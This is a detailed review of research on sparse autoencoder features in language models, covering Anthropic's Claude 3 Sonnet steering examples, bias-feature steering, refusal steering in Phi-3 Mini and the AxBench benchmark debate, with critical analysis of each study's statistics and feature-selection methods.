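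His count is weak evidence for that conclusion. The lists contain only features that somebody happened to find, so counterparts missing from the appendix may still exist in the larger dictionary. A commenter offered to bet, at 80%, that a proper search of the larger SAE would turn up at least some of them. Aizi acknowledged that the lists might be incomplete and asked how Anthropic had compiled them.

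The matching also depended on judgement. Aizi paired "descriptions of people planning terrorist attacks" with a feature about bomb-making and terrorist tactics, but found no match for "descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks", although the larger SAE's list includes "contents of scam/spam emails". Another reader could easily have counted more or fewer matches. Comparing the directions themselves, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for retrained SAEs, avoids both problems.

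A feature can also fail to recur because a larger SAE splits it into several. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Anyone looking for a single counterpart might report that the concept had disappeared, when the larger SAE represents it in more detail.

The paper itself provides better evidence for Aizi's wider concern. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Across elements, cities, animals and foods, the concepts that had their own feature were mostly those that appeared often in the training data. Someone who starts with a rare concept may therefore find no feature for it, even if the dictionary contains many striking features. Templeton and colleagues point out that the model could still represent such a concept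 through several features at once.

### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Most of the steering examples push features far beyond their usual range. To see what features do at their ordinary strength, Templeton and colleagues removed them one at a time while the model completed a sentence:

> Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is

The right answer is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers. The model's most likely alternative was Albany. For every feature active in the prompt, the researchers set its activation to zero at each token and measured how much this changed the logit difference between "Sacramento" and "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are roughly the steps a person would take to get from the player to the city.

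A researcher who had looked only at the most active features would have missed most of these features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects when removed, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

Three out of ten is still better than chance, because at least 162 features were active and ten chosen at random would include fewer than one of the top ten on average. Activation gives some indication of which features matter, but it is a poor way to choose a short list.

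The second prompt they examined in full was about a man called John who wants to be alone, and the model had to choose between "sad" and "happy" to describe his feelings. Across the two prompts, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect of removing a feature, compared with 0.12 for activation. Attribution had an advantage because it approximates that effect and uses the same pair of tokens, whereas activation doesn't depend on which answer the researcher has in mind. The result still matters in practice because researchers who sort features by activation often go on to make claims about the output.

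Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". When they chose a different alternative to "Sacramento", the top features were sometimes about trivia questions or geography in general. With some other prompts, the important features mainly represented the words of the prompt or the answer, with no interesting steps in between. They suspect that in those cases most of the computation happened before or after the middle layer, where they trained their SAEs.

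They did try once to disprove their reading. If the California feature were important only because Bryant is associated with California, it should also matter for other questions about him. So they asked for his team's biggest rival, where the answer is Boston. The features for Bryant and the Lakers again ranked highest, followed by features for sports rivalries and competition, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

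They say they chose the prompt because its intermediate steps were easy to read, so we cannot use it to estimate how often SAEs reveal such steps. Nothing suggests that they chose it because activation did badly there, so the comparison of eight with three is less likely to be cherry-picked. The main weakness of that comparison is that it comes from one prompt.

### The defence of chosen examples

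On the day the paper came out, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticised it in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*. He praised its experiments but said it relied on "streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept", meaning that the researchers had looked where success was easy to find. He also complained that the paper did not cite Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on interpretability illusions, although the paper's method seemed vulnerable to such illusions.

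In the comments, a reader asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper replied that a better experiment would be to start with a fixed list of changes to the model's behaviour, try to make each one with SAE features, and compare the results with those of other methods. That would show how often steering fails, as well as how good the results look when it works.

Other commenters defended the paper, arguing that only a company like Anthropic could run the experiment at this scale and that learning whether SAEs work on large models was valuable in itself. One also thought that eye-catching results helped build interest in the field. The first argument is stronger, because outsiders can test the robustness of SAE features on smaller, open models but had no access to Claude's internals.

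The chosen examples are good enough to show that a large commercial model contains interpretable features, because a lucky sample could not explain all the evidence for the bridge feature. The feature responds to the bridge in many languages and in pictures, its strongest activations are almost all about the bridge, and turning it up changed the model's replies in a one-day public demonstration.

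Templeton and colleagues supported the broader claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons by comparing 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus described each one, then used the description to predict its activations on new text. The predictions were significantly more accurate on average for features, which also scored higher on the 0-to-3 specificity scale. The random sampling rules out cherry-picking as an explanation for the difference. But neurons are a weak baseline, since Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that BERT's neurons looked no more meaningful than random directions.

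The evidence about the feature's influence on the output is weaker. Anthropic wrote in a public summary that steering "validates" the idea that features causally shape behaviour and are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum shows that its direction can affect the output, but not that the feature has the same role at the levels it reaches in ordinary text.

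A small experiment published a month earlier came closer to testing that. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), took features of a four-layer model on text where they were already active and either removed them or doubled their activation. These changes worsened the model's text prediction more than comparable changes to its activations in other directions. The results, which he called preliminary, suggest that features matter at ordinary strengths, but they do not show that each one affects the output in the way its name implies.

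The paper on Sonnet tests that last point only with features the researchers had chosen, not with the 100 random features. Its results therefore don't show whether steering produces the expected behaviour for most features or only for the few it printed. Anthropic later took a first step towards an answer by steering 29 features related to social bias over a range of strengths and measuring the effects.

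## Twenty-nine social-bias features tested across a range of strengths

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) came out five months after the Golden Gate Bridge results. Esin Durmus and colleagues tested whether steering changes a model's scores on standard benchmarks and doesn't only produce good anecdotes. They ran every test on every feature, so their results include features that did little or had an unexpected effect.

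### The design

Durmus and colleagues (2024) took 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ones related to social bias and political ideology based on the texts that activate them. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* lists all 29 with their indices, including "Gender bias awareness", "Pro-life, anti-abortion" and "Asian food, cuisine, ingredients, restaurants".

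They steered with each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20, a range they call arbitrary. They don't give the unit, but it is probably the feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier paper. With the gender-bias-awareness feature at 5, the model completed the sentence about a nurse much as it had in Templeton and colleagues' example, which used five times the maximum. At 12, the model wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

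Two tests measured general ability: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) measured nine kinds of social bias. Another set of questions, written by language models, measured opinions on abortion and immigration.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of each answer as an estimate of its probability. For a single question, this estimate can easily be anywhere from 20% to 80% when the true probability is 50%. Averages over many questions are much more reliable.

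### The range that spared the model's abilities

Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy for any of the 29 features. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA were similar. Durmus and colleagues call this range the "sweet spot" and were surprised that all the features shared it. Its edges are approximate because the study tested only nine strengths.

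They then looked for changes in bias only within this range. This limits cherry-picking because they set the range by the model's general ability and could not widen it to include a more striking bias result.

If the unit is indeed the maximum activation, three of the earlier paper's printed examples are outside the sweet spot: the bridge and scam-email features at 10, and the slurs feature at 20. The model that identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge had probably also become worse at general-knowledge questions, although nobody at Anthropic reported testing this.

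### Off-target effects

Some features had the effects their names imply, while others had larger effects on something else. The table shows the main changes as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | What changed | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 |
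| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 |
| Anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9 (direction not given) |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13 |

Durmus and colleagues give most of these changes as percentages but seem to mean percentage points, since they describe a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

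Steering with the gender-bias-awareness feature raised gender bias and raised age bias slightly more. The researchers suggest that the steered model may have overemphasised gender bias in its answers. They also point out that a feature's label describes the topic of the texts that activate it, not the direction in which it will push the model. That is reasonable, but the label would then have fitted a fall in gender bias equally well.

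The immigration result is harder to reconcile with the features' labels. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature for immigrants taking jobs did. When Durmus and colleagues used prompts to tell the model to hold various views on immigration, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 4.3% to 55.2%, so the jobs feature's smaller effect cannot be explained by the answers being hard to change.

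Prompts about abortion also affected the immigration answers. The share of anti-immigration answers was 16.3% when the prompt generally supported abortion rights and 51.45% when it generally opposed abortion. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in American politics, and the model has probably learned that association. Part of the off-target effect may therefore come from the association, and a more precise feature might not remove that part.

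The effect of the political-neutrality feature is ambiguous in a different way. Steering with it raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the researchers interpreted as neutrality, but a model guessing at random between two options would also score 50%. The steered model's MMLU accuracy shows that it had not started guessing on every question, but it could still have been guessing on questions of opinion.

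### Why a feature's effect can differ from its label

Durmus and colleagues' main conclusion is that a feature's effect on the output need not match the contexts in which it is active. The highest-activating examples show when the SAE's encoder turns a feature on, but not how later layers process the feature's direction together with the rest of the prompt.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much a feature's effect varies. They worked with three types of SAE for the small model Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They removed the same feature in many contexts c and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens:

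Δ(c) = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

At the layer where a feature was removed, the change always pointed in the same direction and varied only in size. Later layers rarely preserved this consistency, so the Δ(c) for a feature rarely all pointed the same way. For features involved in recalling which country a city is in, the effects often followed a few directions. For features involved in copying words from the prompt, the effects mostly had no simple pattern, which makes sense because the word to copy changes with the prompt.

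Removing nine of these copying features together cut accuracy on one word-matching task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can therefore be important to a task without pushing the output in any fixed direction.

Hoang and colleagues removed features at their ordinary strength. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added features instead, testing 300 in each of four models. Duan scored each feature by how closely its effects in different contexts aligned with its average effect, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. In the final tests, group averages were above 0.8 in the tiny model Pythia-70M but about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan used a raw coefficient of 1 in every model, which can be a stronger change in one model than in another, so this may explain part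 of the gap.

There is also evidence that labels based on activation are often good enough. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) selected features with and without using an output score, which measures how much a feature promotes the tokens expected of it, and found that omitting the score made little difference to steering performance.

### Two features that lowered nine bias scores

In the most promising result from Durmus and colleagues' study, turning up either the "Neutrality and Impartiality" feature or the "Multiple Perspectives" feature tended to lower the bias score in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% (probably percentage points). The overall score fell by only about 3%, so bias in the other categories probably fell much less.

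The researchers noticed these features among many others. Testing 29 features on nine categories gives 261 comparisons. If steering had no effect, about 13 of them would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Adding the abortion and immigration questions brings the total to 319 comparisons and the expected number of false positives to about 16. Durmus and colleagues call several changes significant but report no p-values or correction for the number of comparisons.

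Duan took more precautions, training a predictor of side effects on some features, using it to select others, and testing those on new text alongside randomly chosen features. Duan also fixed the two outcome measures and the rule for success beforehand. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to have cleaner effects did better on both measures, but one of the two differences (p = 0.02) was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

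Several facts suggest that the neutrality result was more than luck. The bias scores fell further as the strength increased, and the features' names would lead one to expect a fall. The size of the largest fall, 17 points, is further evidence. If the researchers had used only 100 questions about age, with ten answers to each, the standard error of the difference between two bias scores would be at most about 4.5 points. A fall of 17 points would then happen by chance about once in 7,000 tries, which meets the 5% threshold even after dividing it by 261.

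The agreement across nine categories is weaker evidence than it looks, because the way BBQ works means the categories are not independent. If they were, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a given feature would lower all nine only once in 512 times, and the chance that at least two of 29 features would do so would be about one in 700.

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote questions about pairs of people, such as a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old who meet the new members of a book club. The model has to say which of them was forgetful. In half of the questions, the text does not contain the answer, and the right response is some version of "unknown". In the other half, an extra sentence gives the answer. *PakBBQ* (2025), a version of the test adapted for another culture, sets out the usual bias score:

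s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

For questions without enough information, the score is s × (1 − accuracy).

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60% of these questions, and picks the stereotyped person 75% of the time when it names someone. Then s is 0.5 and the bias score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If steering raises the share of "unknown" answers to 80%, the bias score halves to 0.1, even though the model still picks the stereotyped person 75% of the time when it names someone. A general shift towards "unknown" could lower all nine scores in this way, and the nine drops would then reflect a single real effect of steering.

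Anthropic had run into a similar problem before. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how some of the company's models got a bias score of 0 on BBQ because they weren't answering the questions. The score had seemed like good news until one of BBQ's developers asked whether the models were answering at all.

The accuracy results do not rule this out for the two neutrality features. Steering with "Neutrality and Impartiality" slightly lowered BBQ accuracy, as a shift towards "unknown" might. Steering with "Multiple Perspectives" left accuracy steady, but a shift towards "unknown" could do that too, since it would raise accuracy on half of the questions and lower it on the other half. Separate accuracy figures for the two halves would show whether this happened.

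Other checks would need little new work. For each of the two features, the list of 29 includes a very similar one: "Objectivity, impartiality, unbiasedness" and "Balanced presentation of viewpoints". If the similar features had similar effects, chance would be a much less likely explanation, but Durmus and colleagues do not discuss them. Testing new questions would also help. Parrish and colleagues built most categories from only 25 templates, each of which yields many similar questions, so the steered model might be responding to those particular wordings.

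The largest falls in bias are probably not due to chance. It is less clear that the two features reduce stereotyping rather than make the model more reluctant to choose an answer.

### Steering a model to refuse

Durmus and colleagues found a range of strengths that did little harm, but in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that the strengths they needed did serious harm. They wanted Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini to refuse dangerous requests more often. To find candidate features, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal, rather than reading top examples from a large dataset.

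They clamped each of the 52 features to an activation of 12 and tested the model on 250 prompts sampled from Wild Guard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests. They chose 12 because in earlier trials outputs usually began to change above 10. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, from about 58% to 97%. With this many candidates and prompts, luck alone might produce a best result about seven points above the baseline, so this feature's effect was clearly real.

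O'Brien and colleagues then tried a range of clamp values and kept two: 10 as a compromise and 12 for maximum refusal.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
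| GSM8K accuracy (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals did not cause its drop in accuracy. On MMLU, it chose option C far too often. Steering only when a separate classifier judged a prompt unsafe avoided most of the accuracy loss. With this method, the model refused 85.9% of unsafe prompts and scored 66.2% on MMLU.

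The selection rule accounts for some of the damage. O'Brien and colleagues chose the feature that increased refusals most, a rule that favours features that disrupt the model. Clamping the runner-up, feature 20528, to the same value did less damage. The model then refused 79.1% of unsafe prompts and only 19.5% of safe ones, and its GSM8K accuracy was 76.9%, but its MMLU accuracy still fell to 57.5%.

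The first version of the paper also tested feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy, to find out whether refusal features are unusually damaging. Turning it up could lower benchmark accuracy even more than turning up the refusal feature did. When a user asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model credited the characters to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the losses come from the limits of feature steering in general rather than from a trade-off between safety and ability.

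The philosophy feature, Feature 216, shows that a feature unrelated to safety can cause such losses, but it was not a random control. It came from the same 52 candidates, and in the first round of tests it had cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 34%, the lowest rate of any candidate, while raising refusals of safe prompts to 30%. Most candidates had much weaker effects, with 39 of the 52 leaving the refusal rate for unsafe prompts within ten points of the baseline. Feature 216 was therefore one of the most disruptive features available, and its benchmark losses are probably larger than a typical feature's. Clamping features drawn at random from the SAE's 24,576 to the same value would give a better estimate of typical losses.

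## The AxBench benchmark and choosing features by their effect on output

Anthropic chose its 29 features for their connection to social bias and politics. *AxBench*, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, tests SAE steering on hundreds of unrelated concepts and compares it with other ways of controlling a model. SAE steering did badly in this comparison. Later that year, Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark's tests had used the wrong features, and that choosing features by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as good.

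### How AxBench scores a method

The concepts in the benchmark are Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features, and each label is based on the texts that activate its feature. Wu and colleagues used 500 labels for each layer they tested, and steered towards each concept with the feature that the label came from. This favours SAEs in one way, because every concept has a feature, but a wrong label counts as a failure of steering.

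For each concept, the researchers sampled ten ordinary instructions. While the model answered, they added the feature's direction v to the residual stream:

h′ = h + k · m · v

m is the feature's maximum activation according to Neuronpedia, and k is one of 14 multipliers. The best k for each concept was chosen on five of the instructions and results were reported on the other five, so a k that did well on the first five by chance gained no advantage on the rest.

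A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept (C), whether it responds to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any rating is 0. One SAE-steered answer in the paper has ratings of 1, 1 and 2, so it scores 3 ÷ (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. A prompted answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. Their ordinary averages are similar, at 1.33 and 1.67. The choice of mean matters much more for an answer that only repeats the concept's name. With ratings of 2, 0 and 0, its ordinary average would be 0.67, but its score would be 0. The Eiffel Tower replication, discussed later, uses the same three kinds of rating.

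On the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering averaged 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Prompting, in which another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, averaged 1.075 and 1.072. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three ratings are 1, so at least 81% of the SAE-steered answers at layer 20 and at least 86% at layer 31 scored zero. More than half of the prompted answers scored above zero.

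*Steering LLMs?* points out that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But SAEs also scored lower than methods that change the model's internals. One of these, ReFT-r1, learns a steering direction from labelled examples and scored 0.630 and 0.401.

Wu and colleagues also replaced each concept's feature with the one whose activations best separated texts about the concept from other texts. Steering with these better detectors scored 0.186 and 0.143, almost the same as before.

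### Input scores and output scores

Anthropic had already noted that the texts that activate a feature need not match its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues start from this problem and measure a feature's activation and its effect separately, using a list of tokens that they expect the feature to promote.

The list comes from the logit lens, a shortcut for reading a model's internal vectors. At the end of a transformer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final residual stream into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from earlier in the model, skipping the layers in between. For feature i, the vector is its direction vᵢ:

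logits for feature i = W_unembedᵀ · LN(vᵢ)

LN is the model's final rescaling step. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form the feature's list, ℓ.

The input score measures whether the feature activates on the same tokens. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 strongly activating sentences per feature and collected the most strongly activating token from each into a set T:

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) ÷ (number of tokens in T)

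The output score measures whether steering promotes those tokens. The researchers gave the model the prompt "In my experience," and steered at a strength of 10, in multiples of the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then found the highest-ranked token from ℓ in the model's prediction for the next word. If that token has probability p and rank r, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

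P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P with steering − P without steering

The rank makes very little difference to the score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability in this formula. An output score of 0.8 means roughly that strong steering gave one expected token an 80% chance of coming next.

### "Primary" and "hair"

Two features illustrate the difference. Feature 9508 at layer 8 activates on the word "primary", and its list ℓ consists of variants of that word. Its input score is 0.822 and its output score is 0.000005. Feature 8827 at layer 22 has variants of "hair" on its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808.

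Arad and colleagues steered with each feature while the model continued the words "She saw a". At low strength, neither feature changed the text, which described a woman in black clothes in the distance. At high strength, the first feature made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", and the second made it repeat "hair". Only the hair feature had a useful strength in between, at which the model wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

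The comparison is somewhat uneven because the figure shows the hair feature at its "optimal" strength but the primary feature at a "medium" one. At that medium strength, the woman in the text becomes a teacher responsible for teaching someone's son. The researchers call this no steering effect, but a reader could equally see it as a shift toward the topic of primary school. The output score would not reflect that shift because "teacher" is not a form of "primary".

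More examples in the appendix have a similar weakness. Three features with output scores of 0 appear at a strength of 0.2, the lowest that the researchers tried, while three with higher output scores appear at 1.6, 4 and 6. The researchers chose all six strengths with a rule that maximises the number of expected tokens relative to the text's perplexity (how unlikely the text is according to another model). If a feature never produces its expected tokens, there is nothing to maximise. But nearly any feature would leave the text unchanged at 0.2, so these three examples are weak evidence of what the features can do.

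The evidence from random features is stronger. Arad and colleagues drew 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. Most had a high input or output score, but not both. In the first half of the model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

A few features scored highly on both, and they often behaved like the primary feature. Steering with one whose top expected token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Later layers seem to process such a feature as if the word had just occurred, and predict what usually follows it.

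The logit lens may explain part of the pattern with depth, because it ignores what later layers do to a feature's direction, and early features have more layers after them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, report that in early layers the lens often returns the tokens that activate a feature, while in later layers it better reflects the actual effect of steering. An early feature that changes the output consistently can therefore still get a low output score because the lens gives the wrong list of expected tokens.

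Liu and colleagues examined 215 features for which they had reliable descriptions of both the activating texts and the promoted words. In 29% of cases, the two had the same meaning. In another 64%, the meanings differed but were clearly connected, as with a feature that activates on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7% had no apparent connection. These categories are partly a matter of judgement, since two researchers who independently sorted 40 features agreed on 70% of them. Even so, a label based on top examples usually seems to be related to the words a feature promotes, but often doesn't describe them accurately.

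### Where the improvement came from

Arad and colleagues reused AxBench's concepts and features for Gemma-2-9B, steered with every feature, and then averaged the steering scores of only those features whose output score passed a threshold.

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
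| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (a form of fine-tuning), as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The claimed improvement of two to three times compares the filtered scores with AxBench's, but the unfiltered scores were already higher than AxBench's for the same features. This difference accounts for three quarters of the total rise at layer 31, from 0.140 to 0.387, and 29% of the rise at layer 20. Filtering raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

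Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. They drew instructions from different datasets than AxBench did, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini. Either change could have had a large effect on the scores.

They also chose strengths by a different rule, the ratio of expected tokens to perplexity. This probably does not explain the rise, because when Liu and colleagues applied both rules to the same steered outputs from the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the ratio rule gave a lower average, 0.105 compared with 0.140 for AxBench's own rule.

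Arad and colleagues also averaged in a different order from AxBench, which can raise scores but never lower them. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers, as *Steering LLMs?* describes. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer ignores the concept but is otherwise perfect (0, 2, 2) and another only repeats the concept's name (2, 0, 0). AxBench gives both a score of 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 1, although neither answer is good. It is unknown how much of the rise this explains, but anyone with the individual ratings could calculate it in minutes.

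These differences also affect the comparison with other methods, whose scores come directly from the AxBench paper. Arad and colleagues write in their published abstract that filtered SAEs match existing supervised methods. In the table, filtered SAEs score higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 but lower at layer 20, and lower than LoRA at both layers. Only the SAE scores benefited from the more generous averaging, so a fair ranking would require rerunning every method under the same rules.

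### The concepts that drop out

In AxBench, each concept has one feature. When that feature fails the filter, Arad and colleagues drop the concept from the average instead of looking for a better feature, which improves the score without improving the steering of any concept.

They do not report how many concepts remained, but the averages set a limit. Let q be the share of concepts that passed. The unfiltered average combines those that passed with those that did not:

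0.293 = q × 0.546 + (1 − q) × (average of the dropped concepts)

Scores cannot be negative, so q × 0.546 is at most 0.293 and q is at most 54%. If both averages come from the same outputs, the strictest filter removed at least 46% of the concepts at layer 20 and, by the same calculation, at least 18% at layer 31. The shares removed may be much higher. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the researchers' randomly sampled features, and the best scores in the table use a stricter threshold of 0.1. At layer 20, the average fell between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01 before jumping to its highest value, which suggests that few concepts were left and the results were noisy.

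Whether this is a problem depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know whether SAE features can ever steer well has good reason to set aside those that cannot, and the output score does so by a fixed rule, without using the judged answers. In the researchers' own tests, random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement, so the output score helps identify which features work. But those tests measured success by counting tokens from ℓ, the same list that the output score uses, so some agreement was guaranteed. The AxBench ratings are better evidence because the judge sees the concept's label instead of that list.

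For someone who wants to steer towards a given concept, the unfiltered average is closer to what they would get, because dropped concepts count as failures. Prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 were scored on all 500 concepts at each layer. The concepts that pass the filter may be easier for every method, since a feature passes by promoting a particular word, and a concept with an obvious word attached is also easy for a model to mention when asked. Nobody has reported the other methods' scores on those concepts alone.

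Liu and colleagues address this problem by plotting the average score against coverage, the share of concepts kept, so that readers can see how many concepts a filter discards to reach a given score. They tested 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using AxBench's procedure. Their filter relies on DAFI, an AI agent that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. Across all levels of coverage, this filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score. Filtering by output score was therefore about 6% worse than not filtering. The researchers caution that the model, judge, instructions and strength rule all differed from those in the original study, and say their result is compatible with a real gain on Gemma-2-9B.

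### One strong push on one prompt

Arad and colleagues calculate the output score at one strength, on one three-word prompt, and for one next token, so it takes only about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor. At that rate, scoring a dictionary of 16,000 features takes a little over a day.

The strength of 10 is higher than the best strengths of the three successful features in the appendix. At such strengths, features tend to produce the same word repeatedly, as the hair feature did. A feature that does this on the first token gets an excellent output score. On Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues found that the average score declined once the strength exceeded twice the maximum activation, and that repetition dominated from three times upwards. Features with high output scores were also less reliably fluent there. Liu and colleagues measure strength in a different unit from Arad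 and colleagues, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a test at high strength may partly select for features that dominate the output.

A feature that makes text more formal, or moves a story to the seaside, might not strongly promote any of 20 particular tokens after "In my experience," and so fail the filter even if it steered well. A feature can also have different effects in different contexts, as Duan and Hoang and colleagues found. Computing the score on several prompts and strengths would show how often the result depends on this one setting.

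### Better rules for choosing features

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a measure that needs no list of expected tokens. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored them for interpretability and for steering, using AxBench's ratings. The two scores were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.298. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering.

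They then selected features by how much each changed the model's confidence in its next token. With C as the average of −log p over the k most likely tokens, the measure is

ΔC = C with steering − C without steering

and a large change in either direction counts in the feature's favour.

| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
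| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score helped on Gemma-2-2B here, so the model's small size alone cannot explain why Liu and colleagues found no benefit. The two studies used different layers, SAEs and concepts.

The advantage of the confidence measure is probably overstated. Wang and colleagues ranked the features, divided them into tiers, tested subsets for steering and kept the best subset for each SAE. Because they picked each subset by its steering score and then reported that score, the result is partly due to luck. Both selection methods used subsets of the same size, so their coverage is comparable, but the averages describe only the features that were kept. The paper's headline improvement over the output score, 52.52%, is also larger than the 41%, 37% and 13% calculated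 from the averages in the table.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, argues for steering with one feature rather than several, because many of the most active features on a prompt represent punctuation and other incidental details. To find relevant features, Xie compared prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in the data format JSON, and discarded features that were among the most active in both cases. Three features remained for JSON, and all three had Neuronpedia labels related to it. Steering with them one at a time produced correctly formatted answers 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time. The two features that remained for writing in lower case had labels about unrelated matters such as audio, yet each worked more than 91% of the time. A researcher choosing by label alone would have kept the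 JSON feature that never worked and discarded both lower-case features.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues for combining features when they are closely related. SAEs often split one concept into several features, and ranking features by their statistical association with a behaviour can miss some of them. The paper reports that features steer about equally well if their directions are similar to that of a classifier trained to detect the behaviour, so adding the missed features can work better than using only the top-ranked ones.

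*Steering LLMs?* goes back to choosing features by what activates them, but with better labels. The researchers matched features to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering did about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, but worse than prompting. The researchers tuned the method on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on a second layer and four forums that they had held back. The selected features steered better than random ones even when the researchers used Neuronpedia's original labels and no output score.

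That seems to conflict with the claim by Arad and colleagues that activations have "little predictive power" for steering, and with AxBench's failed attempt to choose features by how well they detect a concept. Much of the disagreement may arise because AxBench needed a feature for each of its 500 concepts, however poor the best match was, while the Stack Exchange method could keep only its 50 best matches.

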